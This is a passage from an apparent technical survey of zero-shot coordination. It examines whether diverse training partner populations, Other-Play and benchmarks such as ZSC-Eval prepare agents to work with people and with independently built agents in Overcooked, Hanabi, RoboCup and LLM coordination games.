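The distance is 0 when the two groups have identical distributions. The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, and 95% of the splits fell between 0.57 and 3.03. The constrained partners are therefore more like people than the unconstrained agents, but someone with these measurements could still tell them from people. The exact distances are uncertain because each half had only ten people. The ordering is much more certain, because the constrained partners were closer to people in 99.9% of resamples.

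The energy distance measures how closely agents resemble people overall, so it can favor a group of agents that covers fewer human habits. Suppose half of all people hold a key for 100 milliseconds and half for 200. If every agent holds it for 100, the distance is 2 × 50 − 50 − 0 = 50. If the agents are spread evenly over 100, 200, 300 and 400, the distance is 2 × 125 − 50 − 125 = 75. The first group is closer to people by this measure, even though it includes only one of the two human habits and the second group includes both.

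The standard deviations in the table are more informative about coverage. People's main-engine presses varied over three times as much as the constrained partners' did, and their scores over four times as much. Some people landed consistently while others rarely did, and the partners didn't reproduce this split. People varied more than the constrained partners on 11 of the 22 features and less on the rest. Nearly all the features on which the partners varied more concern the timing and pattern of their inputs. People varied more in how the flight ended, and at least three times as much in final position, speed, tilt and score. Each person's figures are averaged over ten flights and each constrained partner's over thirty, which makes the partners look somewhat more alike but probably doesn't explain a threefold difference.

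The generated partners behave similarly to people but lack much of the human range of skill, even though the researchers varied the limits on their reaction times and eyesight. People new to a game presumably also differ in how well they understand it, and none of these limits represents that.

Because everyone flew alone, the comparison can't show whether people and constrained partners coordinate in similar ways. There is also no evidence yet that training with these partners produces a better teammate for people. With artificial partners from four sources, the agent trained with constrained partners averaged 250.8, almost the same as agents trained with two more conventional populations, which averaged 251.7 and 244.4. Simmons and colleagues plan to test all these agents with 100 people.

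In Overcooked, even models trained on human games (human proxies) can play in less varied ways than the people they imitate. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares such models with the original players by their share of the team's deliveries and of the onions put in pots. In all three kitchens it plots, people divided the work in ways that the models never did. A good score with a human proxy is therefore weaker evidence of coverage than it may seem.

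Liang and colleagues compared simulated populations with people by training a network to summarise each recorded game as a list of numbers, then plotting the summaries in two dimensions. The simulated partners occupied only part of the space, and the researchers conclude that such populations may not cover the range of human players. The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps similar games together but distorts larger distances, so we can't tell from the plot how much of human play is missing or whether an agent would need to respond differently to the missing part.

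### Does a higher diversity score produce a better teammate?

At least one kind of variety in training partners helps an agent work with people. Strouse and colleagues repeated their human test with an agent whose training partners were all fully trained, without the earlier snapshots. People delivered significantly fewer soups with this agent, and the researchers had also seen a drop with a human proxy. The two agents differed only in their training partners, so this is good evidence that a range of skill matters. It isn't evidence for a diversity score, because the researchers didn't choose the snapshots by maximising one.

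Other kinds of variety added less. When the partners also differed in network design, the agent's deliveries with the human proxy went from 10.6 to 9.9, a difference that may be noise. Varying the design did help when the pool had no snapshots, raising deliveries from 4.7 to 7.0. Enlarging the pool from four independently trained partners to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but going to 128 raised them only to 10.8. The proxy is a single network trained on a few games, so tests with it can't show whether the extra partners would have helped with unusual people.

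Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of diversity scores with human results. They randomly assigned 73 people to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one short game of 200 timesteps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order, so each kind played about 36 games in each kitchen.

Three of the six methods are Fictitious Co-Play, Zhao and colleagues' population entropy method and CoMeDi. The fourth, PACE, rewards the ego agent for identifying its partner. The fifth, CEC, trains a single agent by self-play in many kitchens. The sixth, Zhang and colleagues' own CECP, trains several partners the way CEC does and then trains an ego agent with them, also in many kitchens.

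For the four methods below, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each training population differed. They took states from the partners' own games, calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between eight partners' action distributions in each state, and averaged the results. The figures in brackets are for the two most similar partners in each population.

| Method | Divergence in Coordination Ring | Divergence in Counter Circuit | Return with people across the two kitchens |
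|---|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.334 (0.131) | Highest |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.377 (0.137) | Significantly lower than CECP |
| Population entropy | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.366 (0.136) | Significantly lower than CECP |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.493 (0.179) | Significantly lower than CECP |

CECP, the method that did best with people, had the least divergent population in both kitchens where people played. Its two most similar partners were also more alike there than any rival's. Zhang and colleagues note that CECP's closest pair is slightly further apart than its rivals' across all five original kitchens. But the rivals' smallest distances come from Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where none of the 73 people played.

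A developer who chose among these four populations by divergence would have passed over the one that produced the best agent, so the score failed here as a guide to choosing a method. This doesn't show that less divergence is better, because CECP differs from the other methods in other ways that could explain its success.

One of these is the range of kitchens. The rivals trained separately in each kitchen where they would play, while CECP trained in many different generated kitchens that didn't include the five original ones. CECP builds on earlier work by Jha and colleagues, who found that this kind of training can produce agents that work well with people even without a population of partners. An agent that can't memorise one kitchen may have to attend more closely to what its partner is doing.

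CECP's ego agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. When the researchers removed this task, returns with separately trained agents clearly fell. They didn't repeat that test with people, so the human results don't show how much the partners, the kitchens and the prediction task each contributed.

Results from a simpler game provide some evidence that the partners did contribute. In this game, two players have to both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. With new partners and new goal locations, CEC earned about half as much as CECP. CEC has the varied environments but not the partner population. However, it also lacks the prediction task, and the new partners were simulated.

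The divergence figures also have limitations. Each population's figure comes from states that its own partners reached, so the methods aren't compared in the same situations. CECP's partners also played in kitchens they hadn't trained in. The figures describe eight partners per method, but the CECP ego agent trained with six partners, each at three stages of training. If all eight were fully trained, the figures leave out the range of skill that helped so much in Strouse and colleagues' experiment.

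CoMeDi's population has the highest divergence in both columns of the table, but an agent trained with a CoMeDi population did poorly with people in Liang and colleagues' human study. That study used Multi-strategy Counter, which is based on Counter Circuit, and the agent never learned to use tomatoes. The agent trained with the entropy method scored 64 with people, the best score for any agent trained directly with a simulated population. The two studies trained their populations separately and used different versions of the kitchen, so this comparison is only suggestive.

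Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi avoids populations with both onion and tomato cooks because mixing the two recipes can leave the kitchen in a state from which the players can't recover. A search for incompatible partners ought to find both kinds of cook, since they are highly incompatible. But CoMeDi's mixed-play reward would discourage this, because a tomato cook can't earn much after an onion cook has spoiled the pot. The reward is meant to guard against sabotage, but it may also have excluded an ordinary human preference.

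Widening a population doesn't always improve scores with people either. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains the ego agent with partners sampled from a generative model. With a model fitted to the entropy population's games, the score with people in Multi-strategy Counter rose from 64 to 88. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) found the opposite in a kitchen called Pipeline, where a soup requires a longer chain of handovers. Ten people averaged 217.0 with an agent trained by the entropy method and 173.7 with a GAMMA agent built on that method. The sample is small, and they didn't test the difference between those two agents.

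The new agent averaged 251.4, significantly more than both. Its training population also has a diversity bonus, along with a reward for actions that prompt a teammate to follow up. The agent receives a further reward when the team's play starts to resemble that of the highest-scoring simulated teams. In another test, ten pairs of people each worked with one agent in a three-player version of Forced Coordination. The new agent averaged 479.1, against 435.1 for the entropy agent and 423.0 for GAMMA. In kitchens where a good division of labour is hard to find by chance, the partners' competence at working together may matter as much as their variety.

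All these studies compare complete training methods. A direct test of a diversity score would train the same kind of ego agent in the same kitchens, with populations that are equally skilled and differ only in the score. It would then pair the agents with people.

### What simulated partners may lack

The behavioural records suggest several human characteristics that a population can miss, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

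The best-supported difference between people and skilled generated partners is that people are slower. In Lunar Lander, people pressed the side thrusters less than a sixth as many times as the unconstrained agents did. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues found that people spend little of the game moving. Partners trained by self-play or in a joint population don't move this little once they are skilled, so an ego agent trained only with them has never had to work around a cook who stands still. The Fictitious Co-Play pool does contain partners that move little. The ego agent trained with that pool moved 35% of the time when playing with people, more than any other agent, and the researchers take this as a sign that it got stuck behind its partner less often.

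People also make mistakes, and snapshots of simulated partners from early in training often stand in for error-prone players. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this substitution has some merit. They trained a classifier to predict a simulated partner's stage of training from the ego agent's internal state, and applied it to games with people. On average, the people it classified as fully trained reported the most experience with Overcooked. The relationship was loose, and it concerns overall skill rather than the particular mistakes people make.

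There is less evidence about changes of plan. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study said they had started leaving onions on the counter to save time, and noticed the agent doing the same. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which describes software for running such studies online, reports that people working with an AI partner tended to deliver dishes rather than fill pots, with no observable change in overall team performance. So people may choose their role partly based on their teammate. But these observations don't show that simulated partners change plans less often than people do, because that would require measuring both in the same way.

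People also learn as they play. In the same paper, pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out shared strategies. A frozen training partner may react to events within a game, but it starts the next one with the same policy, so an ego agent trained with such partners has no experience of a teammate who gets better or remembers what worked last time. Most human tests are too short to reveal this weakness. Games lasted a minute in Strouse and colleagues' and Liang and colleagues' studies, and Zhang and colleagues' participants met each agent only once.

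People's scores with an agent are also an imperfect measure of coverage because people adapt. Liang and colleagues point out that a person can make up for a poor teammate by doing the work alone, which narrows the score gap between good and bad agents. It therefore helps to ask people which agent they prefer as well. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study clearly preferred the agent trained on human data to the one from a jointly trained population, though they made about as many deliveries with each.

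Gaps in partner coverage may matter less in Overcooked than in most games, because in most of its kitchens one capable cook can make soup without help. In Hanabi, a person can't make up for hints the agent misinterprets by working harder, so a gap that would lose a few soups in Overcooked could ruin the game.

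## Do generated partners cover agents built by other developers?

People are slow and make mistakes, and simulated partners often lack these traits. An agent from another developer may be fast and highly skilled but have different weaknesses from a person's. For example, it may follow one convention perfectly and fail with any teammate that follows another. A person would probably notice the problem and work around it, but a rigid agent may repeat the same useless move until the game ends. Outsiders may not know which algorithm or reward the developer used. The agent may also be adapting to the ego agent while the ego agent adapts to it.

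### Two agents that adapt to each other

Suppose the corner game lasts for many rounds. In each round, both players pick a corner at the same time, then see where the other went. The training population has one partner for each corner, and each partner returns to its corner every round. This population covers every destination, and an ego agent trained with it will learn to go wherever its partner went in the previous round, scoring 1 per round from the second round on.

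Suppose another developer trains an agent in the same way, and the two agents are paired. If they start at the same corner, they stay together. If one starts at A and the other at B, each copies the other's last choice, so they swap corners every round and never meet. With random starting corners, their average score is 0.25 per round.

A little randomness would solve the problem. If each agent tosses a coin after a miss to decide whether to copy or stay put, then half the time exactly one of them copies and they meet. But with a partner that never moves, tossing a coin takes one round longer on average than always copying. Training with fixed partners therefore discourages the randomness that two adaptive agents need.

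The copying rule is technically a fixed policy, since it maps what the agent has seen to an action. A developer could therefore add copiers to the population, although some diversity metrics, such as BRDiv, tend to exclude followers. A partner that keeps training between games is harder to include because its policy changes in response to the ego agent. A frozen snapshot captures only how it plays now, so the developer would also have to simulate its learning algorithm.

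### Two kinds of cross-play

Policies that trained separately can still have a lot in common. Lucas and Allen therefore distinguish two kinds of cross-play for a training algorithm α:

- Intra-algorithm cross-play is the average of J(π, π′) when π and π′ come from separate runs of α.
- Inter-algorithm cross-play is the average of J(π, π′) when π comes from α and π′ comes from a different algorithm in a chosen pool.

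The average score of 2.52 for self-play agents in Hanabi is intra-algorithm, meaning that the paired agents were trained with the same algorithm. Inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained with different algorithms, is closer to meeting another developer's agent, but the score depends on which agents are in the pool. One laboratory can also run all the algorithms, with the same code and the same idea of what a good partner looks like.

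### Other-Play and a shared training method

Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method does not need to cover every convention because it assumes that the other developers also train their agents for zero-shot coordination. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they get its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

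Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Two agents trained separately pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11. Other-Play instead trains an agent with copies of itself that see the game under different labels. It maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π, φ(π)) over relabellings φ,

where each φ is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but can't move the tenth. If an agent chooses the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine, its score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is highest at p = 1, so every Other-Play agent pulls the 0.9 lever, and any two of them score 0.9.

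An agent trained with a population of self-play partners would never learn this. Those partners all choose levers that pay 1, so the agent's best response is to choose one of those nine. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses this contrast to separate zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. An agent prepared for self-play partners and an agent prepared for Other-Play partners should pull different levers, and they score 0 when paired with each other.

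The best lever therefore depends on the partners. Suppose a fraction q of them use Other-Play and the rest have each settled on one of the nine levers at random. Choosing the tenth lever earns 0.9q on average, and choosing any other earns (1 − q)/9. The tenth is better once q exceeds about 11%. A developer who knows roughly how other developers train their agents can make this choice without measuring partner diversity.

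In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of swapping card colours. Other-Play raised the average score of agents trained separately with the same algorithm from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25 when they were paired with each other. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, Other-Play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The artificial partners all came from the same laboratory and differed in random seed and network design.

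Some private conventions survived Other-Play training. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours leaves this convention unchanged, so Other-Play does not penalise it.

### Why a shared method may not be enough

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method for all developers to adopt, and that none could gain by switching. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that only one policy maximises the Other-Play score.

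To analyse the problem, they define a label-free coordination game. Each developer receives the same game with its players, actions and observations randomly relabelled, and trains a team on that version with an agreed algorithm. One agent from each developer's team then plays in the original game.

The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 if they pick the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. With no labels to guide them, they have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

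Repeating and switching are equally good if both players do the same. In the first round, the expected score is 0. In the second, players who matched earn 1 and the others earn 0 on average, so the expected total is 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. Other-Play learned both policies about equally often, so agents from separate runs would average about 0. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may explain some of the gap of more than 8 points between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

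One solution is for the developers to share a tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with this function and keeps the highest scorer. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is optimal in the label-free game, and it worked in their experiments. They still consider it unsatisfactory because the function can be arbitrary. They used a randomly initialised neural network, and everyone had to use the same random seed, which in effect means agreeing on a convention.

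They propose that developers instead share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether separate implementations of one idea are compatible. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as network design, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. Eleven versions produced competent players, with eight agents each. Agents' scores averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so the differences in code did no measurable harm.

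This is encouraging for developers who agree to use Other-Play, at least in this game. But the same researchers made all the versions by varying a list of known details. An outside developer might interpret the method differently or miss one of the game's symmetries.

### When developers don't share a method

Lucas and Allen's Hanabi experiment shows how agents can fare with partners from other algorithms. They paired 128 agents from nine algorithms, with 2,500 games per pairing. Five of the nine algorithms are listed below. The base method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), uses self-play, and "prediction" is the extra task of predicting which cards are playable.

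| Training method | Self-play | Intra-algorithm cross-play | Inter-algorithm cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD with prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD with prediction and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD with prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Adding Other-Play to SAD with prediction raised the score by 4.4 points when the partner used the same method, but didn't raise it when the partner used another. Off-Belief Learning, a more extreme case, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, which leads separate runs to the same policy. Its agents worked together perfectly but averaged only 5.2 with agents from other algorithms, and 1.0 with agents from the three algorithms that weren't designed for coordination with unfamiliar partners.

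Any-Play, which rewards training partners for being recognisable, had the highest inter-algorithm score, at 14.2. This suggests that practising with varied partners can help an agent work with partners trained by unfamiliar algorithms. But Any-Play led by only 1.1 points, and its score was far below what the agents scored with their own training partners.

The pool also affects the ranking. Of the 128 agents, 98 were built on SAD and only five came from Off-Belief Learning, so the average mostly measures compatibility with SAD-based agents. The partners weren't very independent. Lucas and Allen trained 24 of them with code adapted from Hu and colleagues' software, and the other 104 came from three earlier papers, all co-authored by Hu and Foerster.

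Progress in cross-play between runs of the same algorithm may be weak evidence of progress on the harder problem of playing with agents built by other developers. *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (Forkel and Foerster, 2025) reports a new best cross-play score between random seeds, achieved with a standard algorithm by raising the weight on random exploration from 0.01 to 0.05. The partners in that comparison were other runs of the same algorithm.

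### Partners with different rewards

Two developers with the same goal can still reward different steps towards it. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studies this in Overcooked. All its agents earn reward for completed orders, but each also has its own reward shaping, a set of six extra rewards for things like picking up a dish or standing near a pot. Each extra reward has a weight between 0 and 10.

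The researchers chose ten sets of weights and trained a TrajeDi population for each. The ten resulting ego agents then voted on every move. For comparison, the researchers trained ten more populations that all had the same weights. The unseen partners came from an ordinary training algorithm with randomly chosen weights. The table shows the average reward for orders:

| Kitchen | One agent | Ten agents, same weights | Ten agents, random weights | Ten agents, evenly spread weights | Ten agents, weights chosen by a predictor |
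|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

Varying the weights helped. The two best methods improved on ten agents with the same weights by 62% to 119%. Voting also helped, since ten agents with the same weights more than tripled the single agent's score in Random3.

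But more variety in the weights didn't reliably produce a better team. Averaged over the kitchens, the random weights had the largest standard deviation (3.24) and did worst of the three varied sets, so a developer who ranked the sets by spread would have picked the wrong one. The weights chosen by the predictor had the smallest standard deviation (2.29) and did best in two kitchens. They were chosen for high predicted scores, so the resulting agents were probably more competent.

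The test partners came from the same laboratory, and their weights covered the same six rewards and the same range as the training weights. The researchers therefore knew what kinds of partner to expect, though not the exact weights. Another company might reward something else, such as keeping a doorway clear, and these results don't show how the team would perform in that case.

### Learning about a partner during play

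If nobody can list the partners in advance, the ego agent might learn about its partner from their games together. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests this with agents that read a record of recent play and adjust without further training. The agents were trained on data from games with 80 partners generated by Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. The test partners were handwritten programs of four types, ranging from cooks that contribute very little to cooks that seek out the most useful task.

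In familiar kitchens, agents from the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, compared with 7.4 for an agent that moved at random. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, both below the random agent's 8.0. Their scores didn't rise over 100 games with the same partner.

Most of the reward came from the partners. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partner type scored 35 to 40 with any teammate, including the random agent. In those kitchens, the trained agents scored 0 with the two least capable types. In another kitchen, the trained agents scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least capable type while the random agent scored 0, so the trained agents were getting in the way.

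The agents also did poorly with unseen partners generated by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the learning methods were at fault rather than the training population, and that a better choice of partners might not have helped much. The benchmark team built or trained all the partners, though switching from trained networks to handwritten programs changes the partners more than a new random seed would. Each partner's policy was also fixed, so the test doesn't cover two agents that adapt to each other.

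### Robot soccer with other teams' robots

RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, has tested agents with teammates built by other organisations. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, by MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, describes the format as pick-up soccer. Organisers form teams by randomly choosing players from different entrants, and nobody knows their teammates before the game. The challenge ran in three leagues in 2013, one with physical robots and two in simulation. By 2014, the physical-robot challenge involved 23 organisations and 300 minutes of play, according to Genter, Stone and Laue (2015).

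Scoring individual players is difficult because a good player can be placed on a bad team. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, use a player's average goal difference. Over enough random teams, the effects of strong and weak teammates should roughly cancel out, so the average reflects the player's own contribution. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) reports that human judges also rated the players in the physical league, where games are slow and few.

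*RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) relays the main finding that, in all three leagues, agents that did better in ordinary team soccer also tended to do better as drop-in players with unfamiliar teammates.

In a separate league for adult-sized humanoids, one team's skill dominated the drop-in results. *RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2023) reports that the NimbRo team won the drop-in contest with 22 points, against 5.5 for the runner-up. In 2023, its robots played four drop-in games with a combined score of 26:0 and scored every goal, according to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024). A robot that can walk to the ball and score alone has little need to know its teammates' conventions.

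Drop-in soccer pairs agents with partners built by other developers, which most laboratory tests don't do, but its scores combine teamwork with individual skill. The players also used a standard communication protocol, so their developers had agreed in advance on how they would communicate. The contest compared finished players, so its results can't show which training population would have prepared them best.

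### Language models from different companies

Language models are now another source of independently developed partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired models from several companies in small cooperative games. One was the cat-and-dog game that Lucas and Allen used, with a light in place of the messages and a wall in place of the curtain. Signalling with the light can earn 10 or lose 10, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

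Many of the models relied on the light instead of taking the guaranteed 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, which worked well when its partner was a copy of itself. In one game it was paired with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which treated "light on" as the natural signal for a dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

A diverse training population would help here. If half of the partners read "light on" as a cat and half as a dog, signalling earns 0 on average and removing the wall earns 5. An ego agent trained with both kinds would therefore learn to remove the wall. It wouldn't need to identify its partner's code, which it couldn't do in a single move.

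Even a single model's idea of a natural code wasn't always stable. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

Shared language can also help models coordinate. In one simplified version of Hanabi, models from different companies wrote programs that worked together almost perfectly, because they all matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Other-Play can't use such cues, since it ignores labels. But models can choose differently when a cue favors one option and the reward favors another. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably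 chose the one with the higher reward.

Hayler and colleagues also gave every model the same written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. Like Other-Play, this approach relies on developers agreeing on a principle. It also has a drawback, because the instruction made players stick to the safe option even in games where they could have built a convention as they went along.

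The models came from independent developers, but Hayler and colleagues wrote all the prompts and surrounding software, which would also differ between real products. Newer models don't show a consistent trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Scores don't always collapse when a team mixes models from different developers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent, from xAI, in Hanabi teams with one to four copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. In teams made up of a single model, the two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between those averages. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models with a common setup. Agents with scores this low may also rely less on elaborate private codes than reinforcement learning agents that score 24.

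Models from the same family seem to coordinate more easily. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found this within the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. A developer that tests its agent with several versions of its own model in place of unfamiliar partners may therefore overestimate how well the agent will work with another company's.

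## Can a test show that the right partners were covered?

Most researchers test how an ego agent will do with strangers by pairing it with substitutes for its deployment partners, which they often make the same way as the training population. A good score may then show only that the test partners resemble the training partners.

### Testing with more of the same

Suppose a training procedure for the corner game produces only partners that go to A or B. A developer runs it once to make a training population, then again with new random seeds to make a test set. The ego agent scores close to 1 with every test partner, but it may score 0 with anyone who prefers C or D. Testing with a thousand more partners from the same procedure wouldn't reveal that failure.

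Such a test still has some value, because a low score would mean that the agent fails even with partners very similar to those it trained with, and a high score shows that it hasn't just memorised individual partners.

The practice is still common. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an ego agent trains with 16 self-play agents that vary in style and skill, and is then tested with another 16 agents trained by the same procedure. The paper also tests the agent with people, which avoids the problem.

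New random seeds don't necessarily produce new kinds of partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed ZSC-Eval, compared Overcooked populations trained with a population entropy bonus. The populations differed in seed, training settings and network design, but their members learned similar behaviour.

Researchers also compare methods by pairing their finished ego agents with one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that this can test a method on partners from its own training population. Removing those pairings is also a problem, because each method then faces a different set of partners.

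The main kinds of test partner can reveal different things:

| Test partners | What a poor score reveals | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out self-play agents | The ego agent fails even with new runs of a familiar method | Whether it can handle conventions that the method rarely produces |
| Human proxies | Trouble with habits that were common in the recorded games | Unusual players, and habits that the imitation missed |
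| Handwritten agents | A specific gap, such as trouble with a cook who only serves | Habits that the programmer didn't think of |
| People | Trouble with the kind of people who took part | Other groups of people, other developers' agents, and gaps that people worked around |

Handwritten agents are the most useful for diagnosis, because the developer knows exactly what each one does, but they are hard to write for a complicated game. People are the most convincing test partners for an agent that will work with people, but testing with them after every change is too expensive.

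Results with people also depend on who takes part and which agents they meet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 35 through a university, while Zhang and colleagues ran an online study with 73 participants aged 19 to 72. They drew each participant's agent at random from eight training runs, so a method's result couldn't depend on one lucky run.

### How ZSC-Eval builds its test partners

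ZSC-Eval is an attempt to get specific, varied test partners without programming each one. It assumes that a reward function can describe what a deployment partner wants. A developer lists events that might matter to a partner, and each test partner learns under a reward of the form

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ,

where r is the ordinary game reward, φⱼ is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and the weight wⱼ says how much the partner likes or dislikes that event.

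In Overcooked, for example, the weight for taking an onion from the dispenser is −20, 0 or 10, and the weight for delivering a soup is −20 or 0. Suppose a cook has a weight of −20 for deliveries and also receives the full game reward of 20 for each soup the team delivers. It gets 20 − 20 = 0 for a soup it delivers itself and 20 for one its teammate delivers, so it has a reason to help with the cooking and leave the serving to its teammate.

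Wang, Zhang and colleagues allow at most three non-zero weights per partner, to exclude very odd behaviour, and keep the game reward in the formula to discourage sabotage. The procedure then has four steps:

1. It samples many sets of weights, which gave up to 194 candidate partners in Overcooked.
2. It trains each candidate alongside a teammate that receives only the ordinary game reward. The teammate becomes an approximate best response. The researchers discard candidates that can't deliver a single soup with their own best response.
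3. It selects a subset with a high BR-Div score, the determinant calculated from the best responses' event counts, and adds less skilled versions of the chosen partners. Without this step, a pool full of onion lovers would favour any agent that happened to work well with onion lovers.
4. It pairs the ego agent with each selected partner and compares its return with that of the partner's best response.

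This comparison is called best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. For an ego agent π and a partner p,

BR-Prox(π, p) = J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p).

The best-response returns that Wang, Chuang and colleagues list for their test of CooT show why the division matters. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the best response earned 140 with one partner and 40 with another. Suppose two ego agents play with these partners:

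| | Return with the first partner | Return with the second partner | Average return | BR-Prox with each partner | Average BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.29 and 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Agent Y | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0.57 and 0.00 | 0.29 |

The average returns are equal, but X gets the highest possible return with the weaker partner, while Y gets nothing with that partner. BR-Prox gives the two agents different scores because it weights each partner equally, regardless of how many soups an agent could make with that partner.

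The fraction is only as accurate as its denominator, which comes from an approximate best response. In CooT's list, one of the ten partners in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen has a best-response return of 0. Either cook can make soup alone in that kitchen, so the response probably failed to train properly. Wang, Chuang and colleagues leave such partners out because the fraction would divide by 0, but a test of coverage may need partners that are hard to learn with.

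ZSC-Eval can also hide failures when it combines the fractions. It uses the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose an ego agent scores 0.8 with fifteen partners and 0 with five others. The ordinary mean is 0.6, but the interquartile mean is 0.8. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but here every score in that range is 0.8. Neither figure shows the five zeros, which are the most important results for a developer looking for gaps in coverage.

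### Five ranks are not much evidence

To check the benchmark against people, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected valid data from 145 participants. Each played one-minute games with seven agents in two kitchens. The researchers then ranked five training methods by their scores with people and with three kinds of artificial partner.

The methods include Fictitious Co-Play, population entropy and ordinary self-play. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) trains the ego agent with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE expands its population as the ego agent learns. The rank correlation measures agreement with the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The last column gives exact two-sided p-values calculated from the ranks.

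| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | Population entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | | | | | | | |
| People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| **Counter Circuit** | | | | | | | |
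| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

ZSC-Eval matched the human ranking at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens. This is encouraging, but five ranks can't establish much. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, the correlation for n methods is

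1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

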